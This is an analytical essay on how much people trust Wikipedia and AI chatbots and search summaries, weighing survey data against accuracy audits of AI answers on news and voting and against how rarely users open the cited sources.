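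Ordinary readers could hardly have discovered for themselves whether Wikipedia or *Britannica* was more accurate. The worst entry was on Dmitri Mendeleev, who helped to create the periodic table. A historian who had written a book about him found 19 errors in Wikipedia's version and 8 in *Britannica*'s. One mistake, which most readers would have missed, was calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th. Readers could more easily notice poor writing, and several reviewers found the Wikipedia entries confusing and badly organised.

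Wikipedia's reputation was slow to recover. Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008), in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, wrote that many people still distrusted it because its text could change at any time, and quoted a Wikipedia contributor who thought it "impossible to trust completely". Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues (2022), in *Templates and Trust-o-meters*, still described a lack of trust among Wikipedia's own readers and noted that students were being told not to trust it. Some of these researchers worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Both papers describe Wikipedia's reputation and don't report poll results, so they cannot show how trust changed from year to year. On science, at least, anyone who accepted *Britannica* and dismissed Wikipedia was probably exaggerating the difference between them.

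### Edit histories and warning notices

Wikipedia's edit histories are public, but few readers want to study hundreds of edits. Lucassen and Schraagen found that lay readers judged articles by features such as images and references. Several research groups have therefore tried summarising the edit history on the article page.

Kittur and colleagues added a panel about edit history to eight real Wikipedia articles. One version of the panel showed recently stable text and a last edit by an established contributor, while the other showed recent upheaval and a last edit by an anonymous user. The researchers set these details themselves and left the articles unchanged. They asked 127 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. The first version raised the ratings and the second lowered them, compared with ratings from another 126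 people who saw no panel.

The panel had about the same effect on good articles as on weaker ones. Participants rated the better articles higher overall, although this could partly reflect their topics, since the better ones included "Shark" and "Volcano" and the weaker ones "Beeswax" and "Disk defragmenter". The panel didn't help participants tell the two apart, because its contents were unrelated to article quality. A panel with real data could help if stable articles really are better. The experiment shows only that readers will believe the information in such a panel.

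Participants also had to answer questions about the panel before they gave their ratings, but people reading Wikipedia at home can ignore the panel. Wikipedia's editors already put warning notices on articles, for example when one needs more references. Kuznetsov and colleagues counted 307 kinds of notice about problems with articles. The nine common ones they chose to test appeared on more than 480,000 pages in August 2020, yet many readers don't know such notices exist. Another system, WikiTrust, used an algorithm to highlight doubtful text in orange. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, readers gave lower ratings to pages with more orange, but found the tool unclear and not very useful.

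Showing readers how an encyclopedia is made can lower or raise their trust in it. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite evidence that some readers trust Wikipedia less when they realise that its authors are people like themselves. But Pirolli, Wollny and Suh (2009), in *So you know you’re getting the best possible information*, found that an interactive display of real editing histories raised the credibility of articles and their authors. Kuznetsov and colleagues designed a small trust gauge for the top of the page that could raise trust as well as lower it. Wikipedia's volunteers would have little reason to adopt a gauge that could only make their work look worse.

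### Accuracy, habit or visible checks

Habit does not explain trust in Wikipedia well. In Pirolli and colleagues' experiment, people who said they used Wikipedia more tended to rate its articles and authors as less credible. Perhaps heavy users have seen more errors or know more about how editing works. They may also keep using it because it is free, quick and good enough for most purposes. Readership can also fall without any loss of trust. Pew Research Center cited figures showing that human page views were down by about 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to generative AI and AI search summaries.

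Search engines became widely trusted while their users had little idea how they ranked results, so visible checks don't explain that trust. Wikipedia showed far more of how it worked and met more suspicion. Its checks may matter mostly because the few people who use them make corrections that also reach readers who have never opened an article's edit history. Those readers would benefit from the checks but wouldn't trust Wikipedia more because of them, unless they learned of its accuracy in some other way.

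Searchers were confident in the accuracy of search engines because they could see that they had found the website or fact they wanted. Wikipedia's readers could rarely tell how few serious errors its science articles contained, and many of them found it easier to understand that anyone could edit the site than to interpret a count of errors.

Grokipedia, launched in October 2025, is harder for readers to judge because it looks like an encyclopedia but is written by AI. References would still reassure the lay readers whom Lucassen and Schraagen studied, even if those references didn't support the text. Stability would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it is on Wikipedia. If a much-read Wikipedia article stays the same for a month, many people have had the chance to correct it and have chosen not to. An AI-written article could stay the same because nobody had used the model to check it again,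 and a second check by the same model might well repeat the mistake. Blind expert reviews like *Nature*'s would be a better guide to Grokipedia's accuracy than references or stability, since they do not depend on how an article was written.

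## Surveys of trust in AI chatbots and AI search summaries

Surveys in 2025 and 2026 put the share of people who trust AI answers at 20%, 29% or 50%. The figures are compatible because they cover different populations, products and subjects, so none of them alone measures how much the public trusts AI answers in general.

### Why 20%, 29% and 50% can all be right

The lowest figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly *Digital News Report*. Across its international survey, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust news in general. Only 10% use a chatbot for news in a typical week, so most people were judging something they do not regularly use.

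The other two figures come from a single survey. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, report the answers of about 12,600 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, whom the polling company YouGov questioned online in June and July 2025. The survey listed 13 AI tools and asked how much people trusted or distrusted each one, "generally speaking". On average across the six countries, 29% trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini. These percentages include people who had never heard of the tool, and leaving them out changes the picture:

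| Tool | Trusted by, of everyone | Heard of by | Trusted by, of those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 73% | about 40% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 50% | about 36% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 32% | about 38% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 46% | about 26% |

ChatGPT's lead in trust over Gemini and Copilot comes mostly from being better known. Meta AI and Copilot are each trusted by 12% of all respondents, but among people who have heard of each chatbot, a much larger share trust Copilot.

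Of the 54% of people who said they had seen an AI search summary in the past week, 50% trusted the answers and 20% distrusted them. If we count everyone who had not seen one, or was not sure, as not trusting them, the share who trust them falls to 27% of all respondents. That is close to the 29% for ChatGPT, so these surveys are weak evidence that people trust search summaries more than chatbots.

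With all respondents included, the three figures are 20%, 27% and 29%. The remaining gap could come from differences in subject, since people may trust a chatbot with a recipe but not with the news, or from differences between countries. In Simon and colleagues' survey, trust in ChatGPT ranged from 20% in the UK to 37% in Argentina, and trust in search summaries, among those who had seen them, from 40% in the UK to 60% in Japan.

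People may also be unsure what they are rating. In France, 29% said they had seen an AI-written search answer. As far as Simon and colleagues knew, Google, which handled 89% of French searches, had not yet introduced AI Overviews there. Some of the 29% may have used another search engine, but others had probably mistaken an ordinary search feature for AI.

Like other questions that use agreement scales, these don't measure how accurate people think the answers are. When asked why they trusted the answers, many people mentioned speed and convenience. One said the answers were "usually close to what I'm looking for", which explains why someone might use a summary but is only a modest claim about its accuracy.

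### Why users trust chatbots more than non-users do

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. "Users" here probably means the 10% who get news from a chatbot every week, because the two groups then average out at the published total:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

If a third of people counted as users, the total would be 26%. Assuming the narrower meaning, 1,000 typical respondents would divide like this:

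| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Among people who trust news from chatbots, 22% get news from them, compared with 7% of everyone else. Most people who get news from chatbots still don't say they trust it.

Trust may lead people to use AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute leans towards this explanation because it found that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. People often come across news on social media by accident, but they usually have to decide to ask a chatbot for it, so their opinion of its answers should matter more to whether they use it.

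Some non-users give distrust as a reason. For Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It found that 49% use AI chatbots and 60% read AI summaries in search results. It then showed the non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
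| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Three-quarters of non-users gave inaccuracy as at least a minor reason for not using chatbots, but more of them called privacy or lack of interest a major reason. People can also easily agree with a reason that a survey suggests, so someone who has never felt a need for a chatbot may say that they distrust its accuracy without having thought much about it before.

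Using a chatbot may instead build trust in it, either because people find that it is right more often than they expected or because they fail to notice when it is wrong. Of the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 58% said chatbots help how informed they are and 10% said chatbots hurt it, but people who had absorbed a few errors without noticing would also feel better informed.

Experience could also produce the gap between users and non-users without raising anyone's trust. If people who notice a chatbot making a bad mistake stop using it, the remaining users will mostly be those who ran into fewer bad mistakes or didn't notice them. The people who quit would then lower the average trust among non-users.

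A third possibility is that some other trait makes people more likely both to use chatbots and to trust them. Age could be that trait, since 17% of the youngest group in the Reuters Institute's survey use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. But age seems to have too little effect on trust to explain much. In Simon and colleagues' survey, 54% of 18- to 24-year-olds who had seen AI search summaries trusted them, compared with 46% of those aged 55 and over. If a population had equal numbers of young and old people with these rates of use and trust, and age were the only link between use and trust, about 52% of users and 50% of non-users would trust AI answers. That is a gap of 2 or 3 points rather than 27. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys about different products.

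Enthusiasm for new technology could explain more, because it should strongly affect both trust and use. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot use is higher in countries where more people trust chatbots for news, but this could reflect differences between countries in general optimism about AI, or in the habit of giving positive answers to surveys. Yet Japan had the highest trust in AI search summaries of the six countries Simon and colleagues surveyed, and the lowest weekly use of AI tools, at 26%.

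A survey that questions people once can't tell these explanations apart, because two opposite histories could have produced the table of 1,000 people above. In the first, trust led to use. At the start, 197 people trusted chatbots, and 44 of them began using chatbots for news, along with 56 of the others. In the second, use led to trust. Only 17% of people trusted chatbots at first, and 100 people then started using them for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a free trial. Of these new users, 17 already trusted chatbots and 27 more came to trust them, which gives the same total of 44.

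Surveying the same people twice would help show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using chatbots builds trust. In the first case, future users would already be more trusting before they started, while in the second their trust would rise afterwards. Even then, a new job or a persuasive friend might have changed both trust and use. A researcher could rule that out by randomly choosing who gets a chatbot.

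Experience may not explain the whole gap. Non-users are more likely to have no opinion, and a survey that reports only the share who trust chatbots groups people who answered "neither" or "don't know" with those who distrust them. In Simon and colleagues' survey, 17% of people said they distrusted ChatGPT, while another 55% had never heard of it, did not know whether they trusted it, or neither trusted nor distrusted it.

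### Health, politics and elections

In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all American adults, said they ever use chatbots to get medical advice. The survey figures don't show how many believe the advice, since some people might follow it without seeing a doctor and others might use it to prepare questions for an appointment.

Many of the people who explained their answers to Simon and colleagues said they check AI search summaries, especially on health or politics, and use them as a first step before consulting other sources. One trusted factual answers "that can be verified by non-AI sources". These comments show that some people trust AI less when more is at stake, as one respondent in Ryser and colleagues' survey did. It is unclear how common this is, because people chose what to mention and saying that you check things makes you sound responsible.

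Surveys about election information need more specific questions than "do you trust AI on politics?" A voter can check the date of an election on an official website, but would find it much harder to check a summary of what a party's tax plan would do. Someone could therefore reasonably trust a chatbot more on the date than on the tax plan, and a question about politics in general would not show that difference.

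Trust also depends on the alternatives. A third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Turkey and Hong Kong, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there might rely on a chatbot they don't consider especially accurate because they trust newspapers even less. People who ask chatbots about politics may also differ from the general public. About 15% of those on the far left and far right use chatbots for news, compared with 10% of everyone, partly because they tend to be more interested in news.

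### Whether trust is rising or falling

To measure a trend, a survey has to ask the same kind of people the same question each year. The best-known attempt is the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, which has asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools since 2023. Programmers' trust is interesting because they can often test an answer by running the code. Their trust seemed to fall sharply in 2025, and Stack Overflow (2025) announced "Trust in AI at an All Time Low" in a press release.

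But the people answering the question had probably changed:

| Year | Who answered | Trust the accuracy of AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People who used AI tools or planned to | 42% |
| 2024 | Apparently only people who used them | 43% |
| 2025 | Apparently everyone, including non-users | 33% |

Stack Overflow's *Hype or not* (2023) states who answered the question about trust in 2023. For later years, this can be inferred from the number of answers. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), about 37,600 people said they currently used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question about trust, which suggests that only current users were asked. In the 2025 survey, Stack Overflow (2025) counted 33,662 answers about use and 33,244 about trust. Only 79% of people were users, so non-users must have answered the trust question too.

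This could explain a lot of the fall. In the extreme case, where none of the non-users in 2025 trusted AI tools, trust among users was 33% divided by 0.79, or about 42%, almost the same as the year before. If 17% of non-users trusted them, as in the Reuters Institute's survey about news, trust among users was about 37%, a fall of six points instead of ten. The published figures don't show whether trust among users fell, or by how much.

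The survey's question about attitudes has the same problem. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. In 2024, the number of answers matches the number of people who used AI tools or planned to, while in 2025 nearly everyone answered, including the 16% who had no plans to use them. If nobody in that 16% had a favourable view, the share among the rest was still 71%. This extreme case is more believable here, because few people who have ruled out using AI are likely to view it favourably, so most of the apparent drop may have come from including them.

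In 2026 the answers changed too. Instead of choosing between trust and distrust, programmers picked the statement that fitted them best:

| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

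Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". It got this figure by adding up every answer except the fourth, leaving out the few respondents who were unsure or didn't use AI. The two years may not be comparable, because a programmer who trusts only what she can easily check might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Counting only the 7% who trust AI with important decisions would be equally defensible and would show a collapse in trust. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because that year's results page gave 33% and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quoted both 33% and 29%.

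The sample has changed as well. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The number of respondents fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to about 31,000 in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Programmers who now ask an AI instead are less likely to see the survey, and they may well be the ones who trust AI most. If so, the survey would increasingly understate trust.

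The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is safer, although the 2023 figure includes people who only planned to use AI tools. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of programmers using the tools rose from 44% to 62% in that year. Trust barely changed. If using the tools reliably increased trust, we might have expected trust to rise too. However, as with search engines, sceptical new users may have hidden a rise in trust among earlier users.

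People learning to code trust AI tools more than professionals do. In 2024, 49% of learners trusted the tools' accuracy, compared with 42% of professionals, and the gap was similar in 2025. Learners probably notice fewer of the errors, which would make the tools seem more reliable. They may also ask easier questions, which the tools are more likely to answer correctly.

### Trust in answers, in companies and in AI's effects

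A headline about "trust in AI" could mean that people believe a chatbot's answers, have confidence in the company behind it, or expect AI to be good for society. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone might think that chatbots are accurate and, for that reason, fear that they will put people out of work.

Pew asked Americans in August 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Both times, 59% had little or none, even though chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% over the same period. Pew slightly changed its question about use, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do, but this probably didn't create the increase, because the new wording should exclude people who tried one once and gave up.

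Views of AI's effect on society are also a poor guide to trust in its answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of American adults expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expect it to be good. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting it to be bad, yet they were the most likely to use chatbots.

Simon and colleagues' survey allows a more direct comparison because it asked about both AI's effect on society and trust in AI search summaries. It found that 29% of women and 36% of men expected AI to make society better. But among those who had seen AI search summaries, 49% of women and 50% of men trusted them. A journalist who used the question about society to measure trust in the summaries would have wrongly reported a gender gap.

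In the same survey, the share of Americans expecting AI to make society worse rose by 7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and the share expecting it to improve society fell by 6. Over the same year, the share using AI tools every week rose from 31% to 36%. The question about society didn't cover trust in AI answers, so the growing pessimism doesn't show that people had come to doubt those answers more.

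Survey questions can mix these opinions too. Simon and colleagues' question about ChatGPT and its rivals did not mention accuracy, so people could answer based on their view of the company or concerns about their personal data. More people distrusted Meta AI than trusted it, while the reverse was true of Gemini. This may reflect what people think of the chatbots' answers, or what they think of Facebook and Google. Stack Overflow's question from 2023 to 2025 was better in this respect because it specified the accuracy of the output. Someone who finds the answers correct but worries about privacy can answer that question easily, but has no clear way to answer one that asks only about trust.

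## How accurate AI answers are and how often people check them

Whether people trust AI answers too much depends on how often the answers are right. Researchers measure this with audits, in which they ask an AI system a set of questions and grade its answers against independently established facts. Results vary widely across recent audits, mostly because the audits use different questions and define failure differently.

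### Answers about the news

In an audit run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing flaws, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

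The 45% of AI answers that the EBU-BBC report found to have a serious problem include some whose only serious problem was sourcing or missing context. The headline on the trade website Journalism.co.uk, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, therefore overstates the share with errors. Trust is an expectation that answers are correct, so it is better compared with the 20% that had serious accuracy problems.

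Gemini also pulled the average up, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three together had significant problems of any kind in about 35% of theirs.

The graders worked for organisations with an interest in the result. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. It also wanted to repeat the research regularly. This would help because AI companies have replaced their models since 2025.

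### Answers about voting

Questions about how to vote have official answers, so they are easier to grade than questions about the news. They are also hard for an AI system to answer. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that American registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places can differ by state, county or precinct, and that they change with every election.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six AI models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. Before grading, they used official sources to write a full answer to every question.

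Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. One model, Meta's Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers say the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could meaningfully mislead a voter. Their grading rules suggest a higher figure, because an answer counted as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, any of the faulty answers, 29% of the total, could have kept someone from voting or having their vote counted.

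OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With only 150 English answers per model, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the rest is too large to be. All six models did worse in Spanish, where their average score fell to 55%.

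The models were much better at rejecting false claims about elections. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about matters such as voting machines and noncitizen voting, no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. A voter who saw a chatbot reject a conspiracy theory could therefore overestimate how well it would answer a question about a registration deadline.

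An American nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (2026), ran a larger test closer to the November midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to resemble what people really type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. Some of those mistakes were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

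The 13.9% is an average across seven platforms with very different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good found that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven platforms answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. The average voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer depends on which platforms voters use. If most of them asked ChatGPT, that risk was closer to 10% than to 14%.

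How researchers access a model may also affect its score. ISD questioned five of the six models it tested through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the public apps. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that part of the nonprofit's test had the same problem. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website.

### AI search summaries

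The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on more than 4,000 factual questions at the request of the *New York Times*, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The share of correct summaries rose from 85% to 91%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported every claim in a summary. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives results for the 1,609 summaries from the second round that it could assess in this way:

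| Result | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 39% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Wrong answer | 9% |

An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared the summaries with the passages Google had linked to, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. This may partly explain why it found no support for a third of claims, while Xu and colleagues found none for about 11%. Xu and colleagues also used trending searches rather than hard factual questions. Oumi used AI models for the grading, including one of its own, and it sells tools for building such models. Its staff checked only a small sample of the verdicts by hand.

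On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. If this small sample is typical, the summaries became more accurate while their links became less useful for confirming them. A careful user who judged the new version by its links might have wrongly concluded that its answers had become less accurate.

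### Why no single error rate exists

The same AI answers can get very different results depending on what counts as a failure. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a test in which Forum AI's researchers put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

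The other audits show similar gaps between narrow and broad definitions of failure:

| Questions | Narrower rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2025 | Major inaccuracy: 20% | Any significant problem: 45% |
| Elections, May 2026 | Factual error: 36% | Error, bias or poor sources: 90% |
| Voting in ten states, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% | Also incomplete or unclear: 29% |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% | Outdated or inaccurate: 13.9% |
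| Hard factual questions, February 2026 | Wrong answer: 9% | Wrong or not fully supported: 61% |

None of these rules is correct for every purpose. An unsupported remark about the history of the polling station matters to a student who copies the whole answer into an essay, but not to someone who only wants to know when the polls close.

The length of an answer also affects how likely it is to contain an error. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims will contain at least one error about 9% of the time, and an answer with ten claims about 26% of the time. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore score worse under a rule that fails any answer containing an error, even if its individual claims are just as accurate.

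Researchers also have to decide how to count questions a system doesn't answer. If a chatbot declines 32 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions but about 15% of those it answered. This matters when comparing languages. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

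The choice of questions probably matters most. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that they made the set challenging by looking for questions that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, would get wrong. Hard questions are good for comparing strong models, which would all get nearly perfect scores on easy ones, but the resulting error rates exaggerate how often people meet errors in everyday use.

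Suppose a system gets 1% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones wrong. On a test made up entirely of hard questions, its error rate is 15%. If only one in ten of the questions people ask is hard, the error rate they meet is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%

Google made this objection to Oumi's audit and added that some of SimpleQA's official answers were wrong. It preferred a smaller, fact-checked version of the set. Webb replied that the scores of Google's models on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That is a fair answer to the complaint about wrong official answers, but the smaller set is drawn from the larger one, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the summaries are on ordinary searches. De la Fuente and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own test. They chose states partly for their recent rule changes and election disputes, and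 say the results do not estimate typical performance nationwide.

Other features of the test could make AI look more accurate than it is in everyday use. Wei and colleagues kept only questions with a single, indisputable answer, whereas people often ask vague questions or ask about facts that changed recently. Because the test questions are public, some of the answers may also have ended up in training data or on web pages that Google can search. These effects probably don't outweigh the difficulty of the questions, but nobody can work out the everyday error rate from a hard test alone.

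The autocomplete questions come closest to ordinary use. At least one clear factual error appeared in 5.1% of the answers to them, including answers about candidates and policies. But this figure covers only close races in one country's elections, so it is weak evidence of how accurate answers are about recipes, medicine or history.

Comparing these error rates with the surveys of trust doesn't show that people are too suspicious, because the surveys count people and the error rates count answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while about 80% of the news answers in the EBU's audit had no major inaccuracy. Someone who thinks that chatbots get 80% of news answers right may reasonably not trust them, because one serious mistake in every five answers is a lot for a news source.

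### How often people open the sources

The Reuters Institute also asked people how often they click through to the original news sources. In the 27 markets where it asked, 4% said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. It would be easy to conclude that only 4% of chatbot users regularly open the sources, but these percentages include people who don't use chatbots for news at all. Only 9% of people in those markets do. Among them, the share who say they always or often click through is roughly

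4% / 9% ≈ 44%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be from about 37% to 53%. The figure for search needs the same correction, which depends on how many people use search engines for news. If 43% of respondents did, search users and chatbot users would be equally likely to say they click through, and if fewer did, search users would be more likely to. The gap between 4% and 19% therefore doesn't show that chatbot users are less careful.

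The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people may not remember how often they click, or may want to seem diligent. Browsing records avoid both problems. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

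| What people did after the search | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The researchers could not see the pages exactly as people had seen them, so they ran each search again in April and counted a click only if the next address the person visited matched a link on the new page. They also recorded at most three sources per summary. Both choices could have made them miss some clicks, but probably not so many that clicking on a summary's sources was actually common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* also gives a figure of 1%, but it adds little independent support because it too uses a month of browsing by 900 Americans, probably the same people.

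The self-reported 44% and the recorded 1% measure different things. The 44% is a share of people who get news from chatbots, a small and unusually keen group, while the 1% is a share of visits to Google pages with summaries on any subject. Someone who opens the source of one news answer in five might describe that as "often", yet never open a source after asking Google how many grams are in an ounce. Some of the 44% probably also overstate how often they check. Neither figure measures how often people check an answer when a mistake would matter.

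The Pew figures also can't show how much the summaries themselves reduce clicking, because Google adds them to some kinds of search more often than others. In Pew's data, summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of those with ten or more words, but only 8% of those with one or two words. Many short searches are attempts to reach a particular website, and these naturally end in a click.

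Pew's click rates, 8% on pages with summaries and about 15% on pages without, could arise even if summaries had no effect. Suppose, for example, that people click a result in 20% of searches for a website and 8% of searches for a fact, whether or not they see a summary. If all the pages with summaries came from searches for facts, people would click a result on 8% of them. If 60% of the pages without summaries came from searches for websites and the rest from searches for facts, people would click a result on about 15% of those. Summaries probably do reduce clicking, since a person who already has the answer has less reason to look further. Measuring how much would require randomly choosing who sees them.

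### What people ask chatbots

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) analysed how people used Claude before the American elections, using conversations that outside researchers can't see. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. The audits of voting questions therefore tested something that people do use chatbots for.

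Anthropic found that users asked far more often for help comparing or choosing between options in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get less attention. This makes sense, because voters know less about those contests and may find little coverage of them. It also means that some people rely most on the chatbot where its answers are hardest for them to check.

Records like these can show what people asked and whether they questioned an answer within the conversation, but not whether they then looked at an official website, rang a friend or ignored the answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they ask follow-up questions. A follow-up can expose a mistake, especially if it prompts the chatbot to search the web. But if the chatbot repeats itself, its second answer is like the copied testimony in Goldman's argument and should not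 make anyone more confident.

### Why low checking leaves errors unnoticed

When people notice few of a source's errors, the source looks more reliable than it is. Opening a cited page is one way to notice an error, but people who rarely do so catch few errors that way.

Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions of a source that is wrong 10% of the time, and opens a cited page for 1% of the answers, as in Pew's data. If they choose those ten answers at random, they will check about one of the 100 wrong ones. Even if all ten were wrong, 90 errors would go unchecked. They can notice the unchecked errors only if an answer conflicts with something they know, or if acting on it goes badly.

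Real users are probably somewhere between these extremes, because they don't choose which answers to check at random. Among people who click through from chatbots to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they do it for more detail, compared with 59% of those who click through from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about the source. They may click less often but focus more on answers they doubt, which helps them catch errors only in answers that look suspicious.

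Opening the page doesn't always reveal the error either. A reader can catch a misquote by comparing it with the newspaper article, but omissions are harder to notice. If a chatbot explains how to register to vote but leaves out a required document, every statement in its answer may match the official page, and a voter who checks only those statements will find nothing wrong. Incomplete and unclear answers were the most common kind of failure in the ISD test.

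Checking so little can still be sensible. If each check takes a minute and always reveals any error, someone who checks at random will spend an average of ten minutes per error found when a source is wrong 10% of the time, and 100 minutes when it is wrong 1% of the time. Few people would spend that long to avoid a mistake about a film's release date, though a minute is well spent confirming the date of an election. People therefore have good reason to check less as a source improves. This becomes a problem if the source later gets worse or they start asking it harder questions, because by then they are no longer looking for mistakes.

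### Why fewer clicks do not prove more trust

Even when a results page had no AI summary, people in Pew Research Center's study clicked no search result in 85% of their visits. About two-thirds of all searches ended with the person either staying on Google or going to another site without using a link in the results. Someone who sees a shop's opening hours on the results page has no need to click, whether or not they trust Google.

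Distrust can also reduce clicking. Suppose a man reads an AI summary about a medicine, doubts it and types the address of his national health service into the browser. He has checked the answer, perhaps against a better source than the summary offered. But Pew's researchers would have recorded that he left Google without clicking a result, unless the page he visited was also among the links. If he had run a second search instead, they would have recorded that he continued to use Google. Clicks could therefore fall partly because people are checking answers in other ways.

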